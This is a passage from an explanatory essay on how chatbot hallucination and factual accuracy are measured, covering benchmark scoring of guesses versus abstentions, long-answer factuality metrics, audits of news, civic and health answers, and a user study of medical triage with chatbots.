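*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, doesn't define truth beyond the training data. A model trained only on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper largely avoids this problem because its result still holds when errors are defined as plausible falsehoods. Its assumption that the training data contain no errors makes its prediction cautious, since false training data would only add to a model's mistakes.

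It is harder to tell whether the way benchmarks are scored explains why models still guess. Leading companies face the same accuracy benchmarks, yet their models' hallucination rates range from 4% to 59%. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51% on a test where its predecessor's was 92%, with only a modest gain in accuracy, so OpenAI must have made the model decline to answer much more often. Accuracy benchmarks evidently don't force companies to release models that guess. They may still encourage guessing, but these figures can't show how strongly, because the companies' training methods differ in many other ways.

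The paper argues that a few better hallucination tests can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing, so the main benchmarks have to change. This has begun to happen. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an overall ranking in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Under these weights, if a model gets 60% of the questions right and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest, one more guess improves its overall score only if that guess is at least about 59% likely to be right.

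Any penalty is somewhat arbitrary, because a wrong film date does less harm than a wrong drug dose. The paper accepts this but argues that a stated threshold is still fairer than a hidden one. A model can adjust its answers to a stated threshold, so the same model can score best at every threshold. Without a stated threshold, the top model depends on the penalty, with higher penalties favoring more cautious models.

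This assumes that a model can judge how likely it is to be right. Wei and colleagues tested this in 2024 by asking models to state their confidence as a percentage. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models consistently overstated it. When the researchers asked each question 100 times, the answers that a model repeated more often were more likely to be correct. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly equalled its accuracy. These models' answers therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their stated confidence didn't accurately reflect. Telling a model to answer only when it knows may not be enough either. In one of the 2025 paper's examples, a model told to give a researcher's birthday only if it knew the date gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

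Penalties can also make a model too cautious. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 in 2025. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. The researchers suggest that a future version could subtract half a point for a wrong answer, which would make a guess worthwhile whenever it had more than a one-in-three chance of being right. The problem has become less pressing at the top of the ranking, where the leaders now score far above 0.

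### What short factual tests leave out

Most of these questions are unlike what people ask a chatbot. AA-Omniscience is designed to have questions that only an expert in the field could answer, such as which county contained a 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case. Its grading marks "1.5" as incorrect when the right software version is "1.5.0", so an incomplete answer can count as a hallucination. This strictness makes sense for a programmer who needs the exact version, but few users would say that a chatbot that answered "1.5" was making things up. The three-grade scheme also treats a confident false claim and a wrong "I think it's X, but check" as the same error. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that is accurate in short answers is also accurate in long ones.

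The tests also run without web search. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect results on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools, so someone whose chatbot searches the web would see few of the errors the benchmark counts. Jackson and colleagues argue that stored knowledge still matters, because a model that doesn't recognise an abbreviation may search for the wrong thing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because an accuracy-only test still rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty when the search finds nothing conclusive.

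A test may start with ordinary questions and then drop the easy ones. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a set of questions that reflect what many users are interested in, but its makers removed those that models found easy. This is reasonable, since a question that every model answers correctly can't help to rank them, but it raises error rates. When Haas and colleagues dropped the 73 easiest of their remaining 1,073 questions late in their clean-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score fell from 58.4 to 55.6. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. The company's launch article (Artificial Analysis, 2025) rightly limits its claim, saying that most models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly when given "a difficult question".

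Testing only hard questions can greatly raise a chatbot's error rate. Suppose a chatbot gets 200 of 10,000 everyday questions wrong, an error rate of 2%. If a tester keeps only the 400 questions that an earlier model missed, and 150 of the chatbot's errors are among them, its error rate on the test is 37.5%. To work out the original 2% from the test result, a reader would need to know how many easier questions the tester removed and how often the chatbot gets those wrong.

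## Are long answers as accurate as short ones?

A user who asks a chatbot to explain a diagnosis or summarize a politician's career can get dozens of factual statements in one reply. Wei and colleagues, who built SimpleQA, left open whether accuracy on short questions carries over to such replies. The available evidence suggests that each statement in a long answer is slightly less likely to be true. The whole answer is much more likely to contain a mistake because it has more statements that could be wrong.

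### How testers score a long answer

Most long answers mix true and false statements, so marking a whole answer right or wrong would hide a great deal. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, instead split each answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. "Ada Lovelace was an English mathematician born in 1815" becomes three claims, about her nationality, her profession and her year of birth. A checker then compares each claim with a source, in this case Wikipedia. If an answer makes *T* claims and the source supports *S* of them, its factual precision is

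*P* = *S* / *T*

An answer with 27 supported claims out of 30 has a precision of 90%. A model's FActScore is its average precision over all the prompts it didn't decline.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check the claims. Precision, the share of claims found to be supported, was 42.5% for InstructGPT (an early OpenAI model), 58.3% for ChatGPT, and 71.5% for Perplexity AI, which used a search engine. Those systems are long out of date, but later studies have re-examined two of the patterns. Precision was lower for obscure people, falling from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT, and for claims that came later in an answer. The researchers warned that tests with only short answers would miss these late errors.

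Precision by itself rewards brevity, since a biography that gives only a person's nationality can score 100%. LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts from 2024, therefore comes with a score that also considers coverage. Nobody has a complete list of the facts that a good answer should include, so the tester picks a target number of supported claims, *K*, and calculates recall and a combined score:

*R* = min(1, *S* / *K*)

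F1@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The choice of *K* can change the result greatly. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on LongFact with a target of 64 claims and 66.4 with a target of 178. Under the formula, an answer with 90 supported claims out of 100 scores 94.7 with the lower target and 64.7 with the higher one, although its errors are the same.

LongFact's automatic checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), uses a language model to split each answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, and discard those irrelevant to the question. The model then runs five Google searches per claim and decides whether the results support it. Testers add a request for as many details and examples as possible to every prompt, as *FactAlign* (2024) describes. LongFact therefore measures answers that are more detailed than many users would ask for.

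### How the scoring goes wrong

Errors can enter as soon as the software splits an answer into claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran a newer checker called VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. When two of the researchers read 300 of the extracted claims, both judged that 24 weren't claims. A claim can also lose its meaning outside its paragraph. For example, nobody can check that Taylor Hackford directed "the film" without knowing which film it was.

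A true claim may have nothing to do with the question. Amatya and colleagues found such filler in about two-fifths of the long answers from versions of a small open model. Removing it lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general questions. These are upper limits, because the two annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw no completely irrelevant statements in their tests of GPT-4o, so they dropped the relevance check. Both findings may be correct, since the models are very different.

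The largest problem is finding the right evidence. FActScore's automatic version checks a single Wikipedia page. If that page is about an actor in *The Devil's Advocate* and doesn't mention the film's director, a true statement about the director is marked as unsupported. Zhao and colleagues compared three checkers with human judgements on 786 claims. FActScore's verdict matched the human one on 70% of claims, SAFE's on 84%, and that of the researchers' own checker, which searches Wikipedia first and then Google, on 89%. SAFE took almost half an hour and cost about 50 cents per answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAFE reads only the snippets on a results page, so it can miss evidence in a table, a footnote or the body of a document.

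When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points. No training method they tested had nearly as large an effect on answers of normal length. In their audit, among claims where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Many "unsupported" claims are therefore true claims for which the software failed to find evidence, so the published precision figures probably understate the models' accuracy.

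Even with perfect checking, a precision score is hard to interpret without the number of claims, because some answers are very short. Amatya and colleagues retrained the same model with five published methods for making models more factual. One of them, FAITH, shortened the model's biographies to a sentence or less, averaging 0.4 supported claims. It had the highest precision of all, at 37.4%, compared with 35.1% for the model before retraining, which averaged 12 supported claims per biography. On general questions, FAITH's precision was 10.1% if the researchers counted answers without claims as zero and 78.1% if they left those answers out.

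Every claim also has equal weight. In a biography, the wrong year for a job change counts as much as a false statement that the person went to prison.

### The same facts, asked alone and together

Short and long tests usually differ in both their questions and their marking, so a gap between their scores doesn't show that length is the cause. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) deals with this by using short and long questions to ask for the same facts. Its test, SLAQ, covers 600 topics from 15 categories of Wikipedia, half from heavily viewed pages and half from rarely viewed ones. For each topic, an OpenAI model wrote five short questions and one long question covering the same five facts. The researchers checked all 3,600 questions and corrected 77.

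The researchers tested 16 open models on the 3,000 facts. The models had 1 to 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Another language model checked their answers against reference answers and agreed with a human marker on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones. Most models got 30–50% of the facts right in either format. All but the two smallest did better when they answered the questions separately.

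Within the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth. The researchers think that keeping track of several requests makes it harder for a model to retrieve each fact. But the order of the facts may explain part of the drop. The 51.3% is slightly higher than most models' accuracy across all the facts when each was requested separately, which suggests that the first fact in each set was often an easy one. Asking for the five facts in random order would separate the two explanations.

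For each model, correctness matched across the two formats for about 73–78% of facts, but much of this consistency came from facts that the model got wrong both times. The researchers subtracted the share of facts wrong in both formats from the share right in both, and the result was negative for every model, ranging from −0.01 to −0.51. If 75% of a model's results match, a difference of −0.01 means that it got 37% of the facts right twice and 38% wrong twice. A difference of −0.51 means that it got 12% right twice and 63% wrong twice.

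The remaining 22–27% of facts, which a model got right in one format and wrong in the other, are more relevant to users. The model was usually right on the short question. Ul Islam and colleagues also switched off internal components of four of the small models, one at a time, to see which ones each answer depended on. When a model got a fact right in both formats, its two answers relied on more similar components than when it got the fact right in only one. This fits the idea that a model can hold a fact and still fail to produce it in a longer answer.

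Errors also came in runs. The chance of a correct answer rose from 30% to 57% after four correct facts in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong ones. Mistakes may lead to further mistakes, but a weak model or an obscure topic could also produce a run of wrong answers.

SLAQ's results may not apply to the leading chatbots, which can recall many more facts than the models it tested and can often search the web. Fan and colleagues tested much stronger models on both short and long answers, but they used different questions for each, so their results can't isolate the effect of length.

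### Why precision falls as answers grow

Zhao and colleagues tested length more directly on GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. They asked it for biographies of the 183 people from the FActScore study at lengths from 100 to 500 words. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

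The decline looks small because the longer answers still include the well-known facts. If claims grow in proportion to words and the first 100 words remain as accurate as before, the other 400 words of a long biography have a precision of (5 × 90.5 − 94.5) / 4, or 89.5%. The added text then has an error rate of 10.5%, almost twice the 5.5% in the first 100 words.

The researchers considered three explanations. The first was that early mistakes cause later ones. To test it, they made the opening sentence false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original opening. A wrong claim did make the next claim slightly more likely to be wrong, but not the ones after it.

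The second explanation was that models become less accurate as the text they have already written gets longer. GPT-4o wrote a passage of varying length about a person's early or personal life, followed by 200 words about their career. Precision in the career section stayed close to 92.5% however long the first passage was.

The third explanation was that the model runs out of facts it has learned well. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points lower when the researchers asked for 400 words on one part of a person's life than when the model could divide 400 words between two parts. In one case, a 100-word biography of an Indian judge correctly gave 2010 as the year he became a chief justice, but the 200-word version added a sentence with the wrong year. The evidence is indirect, since nobody can list the facts GPT-4o has learned, but it supports this explanation better than the other two. The explanation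 also fits the earlier finding that precision was lower towards the end of an answer.

The same explanation can't fully account for the drop in SLAQ, because its questions determine which facts the model has to give. People sometimes make open requests, such as "Tell me about this medicine", which let a chatbot keep to facts it is likely to get right. They also ask for specific facts, as in "What is the dose, what are the side effects and can I drink alcohol with it?"

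### From single claims to whole answers

An answer with more claims is more likely to contain an error, just as a conversation with more replies is. If an answer makes 30 independent claims and each has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so about 45% of such answers contain at least one error. With 10 claims, the share is about 18%.

But errors are rarely independent. One hundred answers with 30 claims each contain 3,000 claims, and at 98% precision about 60 of those are wrong. The share of answers with an error depends on how these 60 errors are distributed:

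| Distribution of the 60 errors | Answers with an error, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No more than one per answer | 60 |
| Independent of each other | About 45 |
| Three in every affected answer | 20 |
| Every claim wrong in the affected answers | 2 |

The 60 errors affect fewer answers when they are clustered, and differences between topics are enough to cluster them. Suppose 90 of the answers concern familiar topics and have a precision of 99.5%, while the other 10 concern obscure topics and have a precision of 84.5%. The average is still 98%, but only about 23 answers contain an error, including almost all of those on obscure topics.

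The weak link between neighbouring errors in GPT-4o's biographies doesn't rule out this kind of clustering. Zhao and colleagues compared each claim with the average for its own answer, so their measure doesn't capture differences between answers.

Figures from real use can differ widely from the simple calculation. In OpenAI's chart of ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled, 4.5% of the claims GPT-5 made in thinking mode were incorrect, and its replies averaged 7.2 correct claims, which implies about 7.5 claims per reply. If errors were independent and every reply had that many claims, about 29% of replies would contain at least one error. OpenAI found a major incorrect claim in 4.8% of replies. Errors could be clustered in the same replies, which would explain part of the difference. The exclusion of minor errors from the 4.8% could also contribute.

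### How newer models do

Fan and colleagues report that models in the GPT-5 family have hallucination rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, even without web search. LongFact's topics are mostly well documented online, so the benchmark is now easy for strong models.

HalluHard, published in February 2026, is meant to be much harder. Its 950 opening questions concern law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A simulated user adds two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim. Except in programming, the checker opens the cited documents and counts a claim as a hallucination if the source is wrong or doesn't support the claim.

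| Model | Average rate without web search | Average rate with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking mode | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5, thinking mode | 64.8% | Not reported |

The test counts a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so these percentages don't mean that a third or more of what the models wrote was false. The research questions also deliberately include little-known papers, and the averages mix two units, since the programming part counts whole replies and the others count claims. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search gave a wrong reference for 7.0% of claims, but the source failed to support 29.5% of them. An ordinary user who checked only that the citations exist would therefore miss most of the problem.

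Newer models have since replaced all of these. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) is a more recent benchmark in which models write conclusions on health questions covered by published Cochrane reviews. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol led with a precision of 0.440, a recall of 0.450 and an F1 of 0.411 across 185 reviews. The best F1 at the benchmark's release was 0.337. A true claim that goes beyond the review may also count against the model, so a precision of 0.440 doesn't necessarily mean that 56% of the claims were false. But a model that does very well on trivia can evidently struggle to state what a body of medical evidence shows.

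GPT-5's results show how much the questions matter. With search, its thinking mode answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and the GPT-5 family made few errors on LongFact. Without search, the same mode had an error rate of 64.8% on HalluHard. Length alone can't explain the gap, since LongFact's answers are also long.

### Do short-answer results carry over?

There is little evidence on whether models rank similarly on short and long answers, and it gives little reason to expect a close match. On the short questions of AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5. In HalluHard's long answers without search, Haiku had the higher rate, at 79.5% compared with 64.8% for GPT-5 in thinking mode.

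Part of this reversal comes from how the tests are scored. Haiku had a low error rate on the short test because it often declined to answer, whereas HalluHard counts errors among the claims a model makes, so declining helps less. Fan and colleagues also found that models declined far more often on short questions than in long, open-ended answers. A model's tendency to say "I don't know" on a short test may therefore do little to prevent errors when a user asks for an essay.

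Amatya and colleagues compared their five training methods on tests of long and short answers. FactGRPO had the best combined scores on long answers but came second to last on TruthfulQA, a short-answer test about common misconceptions, where it lost 18 points of accuracy. But its lead on long answers was tiny, and all the methods started from the same small model, so this is only weak evidence about how commercial chatbots would rank.

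Rankings of long answers also depend on how much weight the tester gives to coverage. In *MAD-Fact* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more precise than the open model QwQ-32B (87.4% against 76.3%), but its low coverage, measured as recall, lowered its overall score. A short test with one fact per question can't predict this trade-off. It may still separate very weak models from very strong ones, since larger and newer models generally did better on HalluHard too.

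Software that warns users about hallucinations in long answers also works better when it is trained on long answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors that use a model's internal activity to flag invented names, dates and citations as it writes. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to an invented detail than to a genuine one. On long answers, detectors trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long ones, and adding more short examples didn't close the gap. On short answers, detectors trained on long answers were less than 0.05 behind those trained on short ones. When set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine details, the best detectors caught only about 70% of the invented ones in long answers.

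## Do accuracy scores hold up when people bring news, civic and health questions?

Fact checkers, broadcasters and consumer groups have audited well-known chatbots on the kinds of questions people ask about the news, public services and health. They have found many more mistakes than users would expect from the near-perfect results on SimpleQA Verified with search tools. These audits examine only the chatbot's answers. Whether an answer helps also depends on what the person told the chatbot and what they did next, so measuring that requires an experiment with people.

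### The same questions every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) is the first report of the Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark. Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some questions were about simple facts and others about contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

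The staff used five criteria. Factuality covers whether claims are accurate, and transparency covers whether the chatbot names good sources and indicates uncertainty. Timeliness means the information is current. Consistency means the answer stays materially the same from day to day and when the wording of the question changes. Civic responsibility covers balance and whether the answer spreads misinformation.

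Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a policy change. Several gave a single answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between its four nations. An answer about prescription charges can be right for England but wrong for Scotland, where prescriptions are free. The chatbots also varied in how clearly they credited their sources. In a handful of cases they were plainly inconsistent, and one failed to give a coherent answer.

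Which?, a UK consumer organisation, found similar mistakes in answers about money. ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to a service that no longer exists, and Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted outdated capital gains tax rates. The most accurate chatbot, Gemini, scored 67%.

SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers depend on the date or on where the user lives, so it could not have detected these mistakes. A chatbot can score very well on SimpleQA and still give someone last year's tax rate.

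Asking the questions every day also exposes inconsistency that a single round would miss, but it doesn't widen the range of topics. Each of the 22 questions is 4.5% of the set, so replacing two or three could noticeably change a chatbot's average. The benchmark is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes chatbots make than of how often an ordinary user will encounter one.

### What counts as a problem in a news answer

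The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest audits of AI answers about news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), professional journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages.

| Problem | Share of answers |
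|---|---|
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant issue of any type | 45% |
| Significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| Major accuracy error, such as an invented detail or outdated information | 20% |

The 45% that news reports often led with is the share of answers with a significant issue of any kind, not the share that contained a falsehood. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* gives 20% for major accuracy errors, despite its headline. The other 25% of answers had a different significant issue, such as poor sourcing, missing context or opinion that the chatbot had added to the news.

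Sourcing still matters, and it overlaps with accuracy. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in an earlier BBC study, chatbots altered or invented about one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles. An invented quotation is a false statement as well as a sourcing fault. But a chatbot can also describe an event correctly and link to the wrong article, which will bother a reader who wants to check the story more than one who only wants to know what happened.

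Gemini also raised the 45% average considerably. It had a significant issue in 76% of its answers and a significant sourcing issue in 72%, while the EBU reports significant sourcing issues in fewer than 25% of answers for each of the other three assistants. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three had a significant issue of some kind in about (4 × 45 − 76) / 3, or 35%, of theirs, so the average describes none of the four particularly well.

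The assistants had improved since the first BBC study. On the BBC's questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, according to ASIS International. Comparing the 51% with the overall 45% would understate the improvement, because the 45% includes broadcasters that took no part in the first round. After the audit, the EBU released a toolkit describing what a good news answer looks like and which problems need fixing, and said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. Companies have since replaced the models behind all four assistants, so the 2025 percentages are a poor guide to how the products perform now.

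*Introducing NewsBench*, a newer audit by Forum AI, counts factual errors separately. Across four chatbots, about 30% of answers contained at least one verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date, number or attribution. The rates were about 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Forum AI graded the answers with LLM judges that it had calibrated against human experts, so the rates depend on how well those judges work.

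Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in the same audit, 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. If every factual error counted as a failure, about 54% of answers failed only on bias or sources. Both are worth testing, but people can disagree much more easily about whether an answer is biased than about whether it has the wrong date. The 36% figure is the relevant one for a user who asks how often a chatbot makes things up.

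Forum AI's ranking of chatbots also differs from the ranking on at least one short factual test. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best main score on AA-Omniscience in November 2025, but six months later Forum AI found errors in far more of Claude's news answers than ChatGPT's. The versions and settings may have differed, and a chatbot that writes longer answers has more chances to make a mistake in each. The comparison is too loose to show that short tests mislead users, but it gives them no reason to choose a chatbot for news based on its score on a trivia test.

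### How the choice of questions changes the result

Two tests from the second half of 2026 seem to contradict each other. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, developed 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had pushed. The chatbots did "surprisingly well". A few months later, the Washington Post tested AI-generated voter guides for the US midterm elections. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026), the guides included races that didn't exist, wrong candidates and wrong congressional districts. Some chatbots had repeated false information from AI-generated websites.

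Both results are plausible. The propaganda stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so others had time to publish rebuttals that a chatbot could find. Far fewer people write about the candidates in a small local race. Full Fact's results fit this explanation too. In an earlier trial, it found dozens of major errors when chatbots assessed false claims, some of them before it had published its own articles on the claims. Its daily questions covered more established topics, and on those the chatbots avoided the best-known falsehoods. A user checking a rumour an hour after it appears can't expect the accuracy a chatbot shows on an old one.

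Testers can reduce the influence of their own choices by using many more questions. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) contains 22,000 pairs of questions and answers about UK government, generated from pages on GOV.UK, the government's website. Its makers tested 11 models. The Open Data Institute concludes that small and large models can both do the job, but that high variance and "long tails" undermine trust. An acceptable average can hide a few very poor answers. Generating questions from official pages also introduces a bias, because every question is one that an official page answers. A person who has lost their job may not know which benefit to ask about, and may describe their situation in a way that matches no single page.

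The UK Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots of the agency's assistant, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions about subjects such as tax, benefits and visas. The agency measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and trust, and was confident enough in the results to start widening access. The pilots have a clear advantage over the other audits because users asked their own questions. But the agency was assessing its own product, and results from an assistant built for government services are weak evidence of how general chatbots answer the same people.

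### Health answers and the decision to seek care

Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports that a fifth of the health answers in an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". For many users, though, the most important part of an answer is whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 US poll in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor.

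*CARE-Bench* also cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. They gave it written descriptions of patients and checked how urgently it recommended seeking care. Its advice was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. A single accuracy score would not distinguish between these mistakes, although the first can be fatal and the second usually leads to an unnecessary trip.

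Advisory Board (2026) reports the objection that the product tested isn't meant to give a single response to a medical scenario. In a normal conversation, the chatbot could ask about missing symptoms and the user could ask what to do if they got worse. This is a fair criticism of a test with one reply, but it assumes that a conversation would bring out the right information, and that assumption had already failed in a large experiment with older models.

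### What happened when people used the models

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran that experiment with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Participants worked through up to two of ten medical scenarios, each written as if the reader were the patient. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. For each scenario, participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice.

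Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for every scenario. Four others, who didn't know those answers, drew up the lists of relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. Command R+ could search the internet before replying. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most used a search engine or went directly to a site they trusted, most often the National Health Service website.

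The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using other sources | Over 40% | No significant difference from people using a model |

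The control group's figure for conditions comes from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which would put its share at no more than about 48%. About 43% of responses on the level of care were correct across all four groups, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

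These results show that a model can answer well when a tester gives it all the facts and a clear question without improving what people believe or do after using it. GPT-4o could usually name a relevant condition on its own, but people given GPT-4o were no better at naming one than people without it. The models also chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time when tested alone, so many people would have received wrong advice even if they had described everything perfectly.

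### Where the information was lost

Some people never gave the model all the relevant information. The researchers read 30 randomly selected conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of these, the person mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, but in the other nine they didn't. Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model less opportunity to suggest other causes.

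The models made mistakes of their own. Two people described similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage to GPT-4o, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get immediate help. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o advised them to rest in a dark, quiet room. A doctor would probably have asked the second person how quickly the headache came on.

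More information was lost between the model's reply and the person's decision. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, about 69% on average, but fewer than 34.5% of people named one at the end. Averaged across the models, the success rate fell by about 26 points before the model mentioned a relevant condition and by at least another 34 points afterwards. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people listed, 38.7% were correct, so people chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

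The scoring may exaggerate this part of the gap. An answer passed if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours answers that name many conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The choice of care doesn't have this problem because everyone picked one option out of five. On that question, the gap between the models alone and the people using them was smaller, at about 12 points or slightly more.

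### Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted the result

Bean and colleagues checked whether MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, would have revealed the problem. They gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. Their exam scores were higher than the scenario scores of the people using them in all 30 combinations of model and scenario for naming conditions, and in 26 of 30 for choosing care. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

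The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the human results, so they didn't show which scenarios would cause the most trouble. This evidence is weaker because some of the exam sets were tiny. Only six MedQA questions matched the tinnitus scenario, and a score based on six questions can change a lot by chance. The overall gap between exam and human results is too large to be explained by chance in these small sets.

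The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated patients, all played by GPT-4o. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than people did. Their results were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care, while real people given the same scenario varied. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario for choosing care, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, and the two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. These simulated patients would have given a developer false confidence, though simulated users may work better elsewhere.

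### How far the medical result reaches

Participants acted out a written case rather than describing their own illness. Someone in pain can notice new symptoms and has a stronger reason to keep asking, but may also be frightened or leave out something embarrassing, so the gap for real patients could be larger or smaller than in the experiment. The scenarios also covered common conditions, which people can often recognise or look up easily, so a chatbot might help more with a rare disease.

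Bean and colleagues wrote in a summary for the public that "people are better off not using chatbots". The experiment supports this for naming medical conditions but not for deciding what care to seek, where people did about equally badly with and without a model.

All three models are now old. The researchers accept that newer ones would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford lab behind the study, told Science News that the models were already so accurate that it would have been hard to add more medical knowledge, and that "the problem was interaction with people". Better follow-up questions from a newer model could reduce the first loss of information, and a single clear recommendation could reduce the second, but exam scores would not necessarily reflect either improvement.

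Newer studies haven't yet settled the question. Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology ran a similar but larger trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which randomly assigned people to use DeepSeek or a search engine. It was also designed to compare these participants with the model alone and with doctors. According to registry data, the trial enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but the researchers do not appear to have published the results.

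Google has tested a medical chatbot on people with real health problems. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. The study suggests that a specialised chatbot can take a medical history safely under supervision, but it can't show whether a person alone at home would make a better decision with a general chatbot than with a search engine.

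*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared people who researched political issues using a chatbot with people who searched the internet. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost exactly the same amount. AISI found this for all four issues it tested, even when the researchers had instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive. An audit that finds many errors in chatbots' political answers doesn't show that people would have learned more from a search, since search results contain errors too.

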